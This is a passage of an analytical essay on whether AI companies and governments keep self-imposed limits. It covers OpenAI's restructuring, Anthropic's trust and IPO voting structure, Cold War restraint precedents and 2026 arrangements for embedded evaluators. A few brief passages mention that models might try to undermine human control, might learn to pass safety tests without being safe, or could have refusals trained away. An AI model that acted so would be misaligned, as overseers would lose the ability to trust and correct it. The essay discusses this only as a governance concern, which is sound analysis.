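In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent its money on charitable work in areas such as health and education. Investors put financial pressure on OpenAI to restructure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion investment in March 2025, could reduce its contribution by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

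Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, asked a federal court to block the conversion. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction but offered an early trial, and OpenAI completed its restructuring before any trial. Former employees and Nobel laureates also tried to stop the plan, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the nonprofit's control. OpenAI could proceed only if neither official objected.

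On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said the decision followed discussions with both attorneys general. It still planned to abolish the profit cap. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when a single AGI project might dominate, but not when there were many successful AGI companies. Competition does make enormous profits less likely for any one company, but the cap was meant for the case in which one company earned them anyway. Altman's argument is not a reason for the public to receive less in that case.

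OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general preserved the foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of the business. The agreement also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to stop a release even if the model met the company's safety thresholds.

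Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, added that directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI also agreed to tell her office in advance about significant changes to its governance. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the business's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was one of them. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

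Many of the foundation's other directors do sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, considers the settlement stronger than the earlier plan but thinks these directors may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". They would have to supervise decisions they had helped make in their other role. Aprill also points out that OpenAI has to publish very little about its governance, so outsiders may not know if the safety committee raises an objection and then drops it.

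To illustrate the loss of the cap with an invented figure, suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion, with the nonprofit receiving everything above that.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the old cap | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
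| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the new terms are better for the nonprofit until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion and worse after that. The calculation leaves out the nonprofit's right to extra shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold. Still, the nonprofit exchanged a large claim on extreme success for a more certain share of ordinary success. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so the cap had never diverted any profit to the nonprofit. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause before it had to give anything up to keep it.

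The promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it stayed in OpenAI's published charter, but the attorneys general did not make it legally enforceable. Their legal responsibility was to protect a charity's property and purpose, and the promise has no obvious cash value.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology's use. Google never disclosed who sat on it. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, modelled on those of nonprofits, that would have kept powerful AI out of a single company's control. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

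DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse Google's money. Afterwards, they needed Google's consent to create an independent body, and Google paid for the research and would lose control of it by agreeing. A promise to create such a body later is therefore much weaker than one that takes effect when the deal closes.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic gave outsiders legal rights while it was still a private company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust holds a special share class, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow as certain dates passed and Anthropic reached fundraising milestones.

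The Trust now elects four of the seven directors, although one of those four seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

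The current trustees have more experience in public life than in AI research. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to governing a company but not AI safety.

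The Trust's powers are also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors, but a trustee who objects to a particular model has to persuade the board to stop it, except in the few cases where the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Trust's approval.

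A vacancy can weaken the Trust's control further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive normally broke ties, so Amodei's side could have won a vote that split the board along those lines.

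### Who can overrule the Trust?

In the original design, trustees and shareholders could amend the arrangement together, or a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this second route a "failsafe" for shareholders. The required majority would grow over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. It is sensible to respond to time inconsistency by making a rule harder to change as it becomes more important, but shareholders would still have the final say.

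Outsiders have struggled to establish how that failsafe works today. In October 2026, loops observed that the company's certificate did not let shareholders override the Trust, so any such power probably lay in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, also describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed rules. A safeguard is much harder to defend when people don't know who is allowed to remove it, whereas anyone can read a country's term limit and its amendment procedure and so prepare to resist a change.

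The public offering of November 2026 made Anthropic's founders a second centre of power, alongside the Trust. Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve special voting rights for them. The founders now hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9 percent. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, these buyers generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

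This protects the Trust from outside investors, since a hostile shareholder can't win a general vote while the founders are opposed. But it doesn't protect the Trust from the founders, who can overrule it if employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic also created Class E shares, which let employees vote on limited matters.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a formal role to much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. That could protect against reckless trustees, and it is more orderly than a threat of mass resignation. But a trust is most useful when the chief executive and employees all want to release a model that should be held back. The people the Trust is meant to restrain might then have the votes to overrule it.

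The founders' share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees will probably gain power as the founders leave. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a new owner to replace the whole board at once. The filing also allows for the possibility that the Trust's share ceases to exist. Anthropic said such provisions would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

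For now, the founders have influence throughout the structure. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee, which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee. This gives her early warning and a chance to object, though not a veto.

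### Who held the veto, and what did they get?

Whether these arrangements lasted depended largely on who had to consent to a change.

| Limit | Who could block a change | What happened | What the veto-holders obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors and two attorneys general | OpenAI dropped its plan to end it | A safety committee able to stop releases, and notice of later changes |
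| OpenAI's profit cap | The same people | They let OpenAI abolish it | A 26 percent stake for the nonprofit |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | OpenAI's own board | Nobody applied it | Nothing |
| DeepMind's proposed independence | Google | Google refused | Continued control |
| The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board | The trustees, though founders and employees may be able to overrule them | It survived the public offering | No published concession |

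The attorneys general were the most effective veto-holders because they did not share the managers' incentives. They owned no OpenAI shares, and both were elected, so voters could blame them for giving away a charity. Legislators who expect a rival party to win the presidency defend term limits for a similar reason. The OpenAI directors who approved the restructuring were less independent, since many of them would also sit on the new company's board.

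But the attorneys general used their veto to bargain. They secured protections OpenAI had not originally offered, and they also officially accepted the loss of the profit cap. Rwanda's extra referendum similarly gave public endorsement to Paul Kagame's stay in office. Requiring outside consent makes a limit harder to remove, but that consent, once given, can make the removal look more legitimate.

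A later attorney general may care less about holding OpenAI to the bargain or lack the staff to monitor it. Anthropic doesn't have an equivalent supervisor, because it was never a charity. Only shareholders can sue to enforce its directors' duty to weigh the public benefit, and most of them bought their shares to make money.

### The cost of tying investors' hands

Defenders of looser structures argue that a developer with rigid rules will run short of money, leaving less careful companies to build the most powerful models. OpenAI's history partly supports this argument. As a pure nonprofit, it raised only about $130 million in donations, far less than it needed for computing. Later investors were willing to withhold billions of dollars unless it simplified its structure. If a careful company can't afford to train leading models, the limits it sets on itself won't matter.

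Anthropic's experience suggests that the objection is too broad. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its public offering (Anthropic, 2026), although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had earlier suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the shares. Zinner reports that the offering and a private sale to seven technology companies would together leave Anthropic with about $117 billion after costs. The private buyers accepted shares that carry no vote on general matters.

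Investors have long accepted founders who keep control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures show that weak shareholder votes needn't put investors off, but they don't prove that special voting rights improve performance, because the most promising companies may be the ones that can demand them.

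A profit cap differs from trustees because it takes away part of the return that persuades people to invest. Anthropic's investors gave up influence but kept an unlimited claim on profits. The capital argument is therefore much stronger against caps than against trustees.

A less comfortable explanation for Anthropic's success is that investors may not expect the Trust to use its powers against their interests. If they thought the trustees might keep a profitable model off the market for a year, they would probably have paid less. The price doesn't show whether investors trust the trustees' judgment or expect them to rarely interfere.

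Raising so much money also creates new pressure not to pause. According to Zinner, Anthropic has contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. The trustees don't answer to these suppliers, and public shareholders can't vote the trustees out. But Anthropic will owe these payments whether or not it releases its next model, so a board that wanted a long pause would have to find the money.

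## Do states keep the limits they set themselves?

A company can give a trustee or an attorney general a legal right to block its decisions, but a powerful state has no authority above it. When it promises to hold back, other governments have to judge for themselves whether it means to. Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They are concerned with American security, because a rival that expected to be defenceless once the United States had such AI might attack before then.

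The rival would fear a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could provide one, but the fear alone could start a war. They use "restraint" to mean having the advantage and declining to use it, rather than never acquiring it.

### What the United States could offer

One model treats the problem as a game. The United States promises not to exploit a future advantage over a rival, and the rival decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose exploiting it is worth 100 to an aggressive American government. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 30, the government still gains 70, so it breaks the promise. If the penalty is 120, it keeps the promise.

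In the basic version of the game, aggressive and peaceful governments both want to avoid an attack, so both will make the promise, and the rival cannot infer their motives from it. The rival is safe only if the penalty for breaking the promise outweighs what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking it.

| Option | How it would restrain the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
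| Write respect for sovereignty into the rules AI models follow | Models refuse to help attack another country | Developers can't make models obey reliably |
| Build limits into AI chips | Models lack the most threatening abilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
| Give Congress more say over the use of force | A president who attacks alone pays a higher political price | A short or covert attack might escape the rules |
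| Place assets in escrow with a third party | The United States forfeits them if it attacks | It might seize them back |
| Build "active shields" | Weapons can fire only after an enemy attacks | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Install automatic degradation | A first strike disables important American assets | A false alarm could do the same |

The first three options could begin soon, but Patell and Guest call the others speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Even the modest options need careful drafting. For example, a bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That requirement would miss an attack by AI-designed weapons, which might be over in hours and involve no soldiers.

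One problem with escrow is deciding when to return the assets, since a government could wait to get them back and then attack. One answer is to keep American AI chips in another jurisdiction indefinitely and let the United States use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if it saw an attack begin.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic punishment. Any party could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed their validity. The procedure worked because restoring the sanctions required no new agreement. Iran couldn't stop this, but a state with overwhelming power might be able to.

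### The hardest case

A rival is hardest to reassure when it is certain that only the United States will get the new capabilities. AI-driven growth might make today's largest deposit trivial, and American officials might change their aims once domination became possible. Patell and Guest conclude that a believable promise might still be possible, but only with major policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

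They expect real rivals to be much less certain. Suppose a rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if it were dominated, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent. It sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get one, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would use it. Multiplying these gives a 24 percent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If American assurances lower the 80 percent to 50, the chance of domination falls to 15 percent and the rival waits. A rival that was certain the United States would get a decisive advantage would wait only if it put the chance of its use at 20 percent or less.

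Assurances can also backfire, because a government that promises not to use a weapon suggests that it will have one. If the promise raised the rival's first estimate from 50 to 70 percent, the total would be 21 percent and the rival would attack after all. Patell and Guest acknowledge that several of their proposals carry this danger, including new rules for secret weapons programmes, but think the benefits probably outweigh it.

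### The nuclear testing moratorium, 1958–1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The pause would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped too. The three governments stopped without signing an agreement.

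Each state could detect most of the others' tests from outside their borders, because explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris and underground ones shake the earth. Small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. That summer, scientists from both sides had proposed a network of about 170 land stations to help detect tests, but governments never built it. What counted as a test was also open to dispute. From 1960, the American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly ran dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the US government did not regard as weapons tests.

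At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. None of the three governments resumed for another 20 months. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It had prepared in secret, and that autumn it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not return to atmospheric testing until April 1962.

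Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, began testing in 1960, so Khrushchev could claim that his condition had not been met. When a promise depends on rivals' restraint, any of them can end it, and sometimes so can a state that never joined.

In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty therefore made permanent only the part of the moratorium that each side could check from its own territory.

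### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, restricted American research to defence and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins. He did not make the promise conditional on Soviet behaviour, and no foreign inspector checked it.

The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. This was a breach by a subordinate rather than a change of policy, but it shows that a leader who means to comply may not know whether the whole government has.

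Nixon also gave up little, because his advisers thought germ weapons were unreliable in battle and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. B in the earlier inequality was therefore small, so weak enforcement was enough.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. A defector revealed the scale of the programme in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

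The American promise didn't reassure the people it might have influenced most. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme. A government can keep a promise and still not be believed if others can't check.

### Anti-satellite missile tests since 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct tests that destroy satellites with missiles launched from the Earth. More than 35 other countries later made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make it too. Russia and China voted against the resolution.

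This limit is unusually easy to check. Radar operators in several countries would see the debris from a test, and many private companies would have to steer their satellites around it. In the three years after the announcement, no country carried out such a test, not even those that had refused to make the promise.

The US moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests is narrow. The United States may still build and keep these missiles, test them without hitting anything, and use other methods of disabling satellites. It had already shot down a satellite in 2008, so it had little to learn from another destructive test, and it depends on satellites more than any other country does. The moratorium is still in place, but it has not required the United States to give up anything it is known to have wanted.

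### Why a government without voters might comply

Reciprocity explains why the Soviet government kept to the test moratorium better than fear of an angry public does. Without competitive elections or a free press, it faced the least public pressure of any party, yet it refrained from testing for 34 months. A Soviet test would have freed the United States to test as well, and each government could usually tell whether the other had done so. Each therefore had a reason to keep its promise even without pressure from its citizens.

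The same government ignored the biological weapons convention, although its domestic audience had neither gained nor lost power. The largest difference was that disease research in a laboratory is easier to hide than an atmospheric explosion. Even a democratic public can't punish a breach it never hears about, so audience costs depend on verification too.

Voters had some influence, since public fear of radioactive fallout helped persuade Eisenhower to propose the moratorium. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests when it stopped, so it gave up less by pausing at first, and the Berlin crisis later gave it a reason to want more tests. Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one cause, but foreign disapproval seems to have mattered little in 1961. Leaders of non-aligned countries were meeting in Belgrade when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and their criticism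 was mild.

Reciprocity is flawed as a punishment because it comes late. The Soviet Union got months ahead of the United States in atmospheric testing by preparing in secret. A state that secretly trained a more capable AI model might gain a similar lead and could use the model to extend it before anyone responded.

AI is also hard to observe, more like germ weapons than atmospheric tests. A data centre is large, but a forbidden training run inside it may look like ordinary work from outside. Patell and Guest suggest that governments might have to track large amounts of computing power to rule out secret sites. Close inspection could reveal how to build better models, which a leading country would want to avoid. And even if an inspector confirms that a model refuses dangerous requests, anyone with the model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away later.

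### Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and their governments published separate accounts of the meeting. Both accounts recorded the view that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already US policy, but China had not previously said it so directly.

The statements are easy to keep because neither leader is likely to want to hand that decision to a machine. They are much less clear about software that sorts warnings of an attack or recommends a response. Such software could shape a president's decision even if a person still gives the final order. No outsider can inspect either country's command system to find out how far this has gone, and the statements neither set up inspections nor have become a treaty. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was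 still urging the Security Council to accept that humans alone must make the decision, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated a call for negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons.

The United States had already tried to get other countries to accept principles for military AI through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, first published in February 2023. Under it, governments should test their systems, review whether the systems are lawful, and keep the ability to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The first version also included a sentence calling for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before opening the declaration for other countries to endorse in November 2023.

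By late 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It isn't legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance. American interest in such agreements has since fallen. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain signed a new statement on military AI, but the United States and China declined to sign. A month earlier, the Pentagon had demanded the looser contract terms that led to its dispute with Anthropic.

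### How an election ends a limit

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. The order also led to limits on the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office gave agencies until 1 December to adopt certain safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, obtain a waiver, or stop using it.

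Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Republican platform had promised this six months earlier, so he was keeping a campaign promise. Audience-cost experiments offer little reason to expect voters to punish a successor for abandoning a commitment he had opposed all along. Patell and Guest call this kind of change in a state's intentions the "type shift problem".

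The reporting duty for developers ended with the order, but the limits on government use lasted longer. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its memo but still told agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI that didn't meet minimum safeguards, giving them a year to comply. Agencies that rely on AI to decide who gets a benefit have practical reasons to want it to work, whichever party is in power. Neither memo gave foreign governments a reason to reciprocate.

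### The proposals of November 2026

Six countries and ten companies first signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, and others could join later. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A copy from the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

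The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting the models down, including during training, but did not say when they would use the shutdown methods. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and both groups agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The declaration contains no deadlines and does not limit what the governments themselves may do with AI.

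Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits either, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, though. The test moratorium was sustained by mutual restraint among the states that most threatened each other, and the signatories can't offer each other that kind of exchange without the two leading AI powers. The declaration also leaves supervision to each country's authorities, so each government would have to trust the others' accounts of their companies.

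Britain wants an agreement with a wider group. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which includes both the United States and China and which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
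- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Compact has no agreed text or signatories yet, so states have no commitments under it to keep or break. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Waiting protects British companies from rules that their competitors escape, but slow international negotiations could delay limits in Britain.

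Guterres, who has the least power to compel states, has made the largest request of them. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the Secretary-General called on UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. It also describes international regulation as little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor, whom members had not yet chosen, will have to hold them to the deadline.

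## What would make an AI pledge harder to drop?

Blaise Compaoré's opponents in Burkina Faso knew years in advance that his last permitted term would end in 2015, so they could prepare for an attempt to change the constitution. The limits in an AI company's pledge usually take effect when a model acquires a dangerous ability. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen, and the company runs most of the tests that might detect it.

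### A trigger that outsiders can see

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls such pledges if-then commitments: if a model has a dangerous capability, then the developer applies safeguards. Its main example is a model that could give a novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal test would recruit capable people with no expertise, give some of them the model, and compare how many succeeded with and without it.

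Nobody can run that experiment, because it would mean releasing the weapon. Researchers can substitute something harmless, but these trials are slow and expensive, so companies mostly rely on quick tests that are easier than the real task. A model that passes them may or may not be dangerous, as Anthropic found with biology. Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities by prompting it badly, or overestimate them because it has memorised answers to similar questions.

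The primer proposes leaving a buffer by making safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it applied its strictest security rules because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A buffer puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to proceed. But it also means that the safeguards apply more often, which makes the rule more expensive to follow and gives managers more reason to rewrite it.

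Applying Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research still depends heavily on judgment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August Risk Report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but its private central estimate was just below double, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

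More data may not settle whether a developer has reached a limit it pledged to observe. METR's main analysis of a composite benchmark score found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the limit took effect at 2, both a company that wanted to continue and a critic who wanted it to stop could cite this evidence.

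Some duties can be tied to dates rather than to a model's capabilities. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can tell when one is late. But deadlines only work for reporting and testing. When a limit depends on what a model can do, someone has to interpret the test results, and the limit will be firmer if that person doesn't work for the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

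In October 2026 Anthropic began carrying out Amodei's promise to admit outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives METR deep access and lets it publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

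Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. From August to October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. AP (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to tell readers where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

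Readers therefore have to trust METR, and not everyone does. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is good evidence that METR will report bad news, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic can still decide not to renew the arrangement.

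Altman had also promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their terms in some detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

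| Assessor | Team and period | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Its conclusions, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | Reports, including an account of the limits on its work |
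| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | Results for released models only, with redactions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. An engineer who suspects managers of rushing a test is unlikely to speak up under those terms.

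OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker promise, and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Since OpenAI calls this a first phase, Altman's pledge is so far unfulfilled rather than abandoned.

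The ban on publishing results for internal-only models is a more serious gap than the short duration. A model can help design its successor for months before customers see it, if they ever do. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. It will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Transluce can also bring disputes about access to the committee, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. These terms connect the evaluators to a body with formal power, which METR's public reports don't do by themselves.

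An evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be false. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly not that precise. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, she points out, and training may just teach models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Anthropic's redactions show how far publishing this evidence conflicts with commercial secrecy.

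### Counting computing power

A promise to slow down would be easier to check if it were about something countable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it and for how many hours. It would then convert the hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals.

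In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. They would cap the share used for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think that year would probably not be enough and should be used to build a more durable policy.

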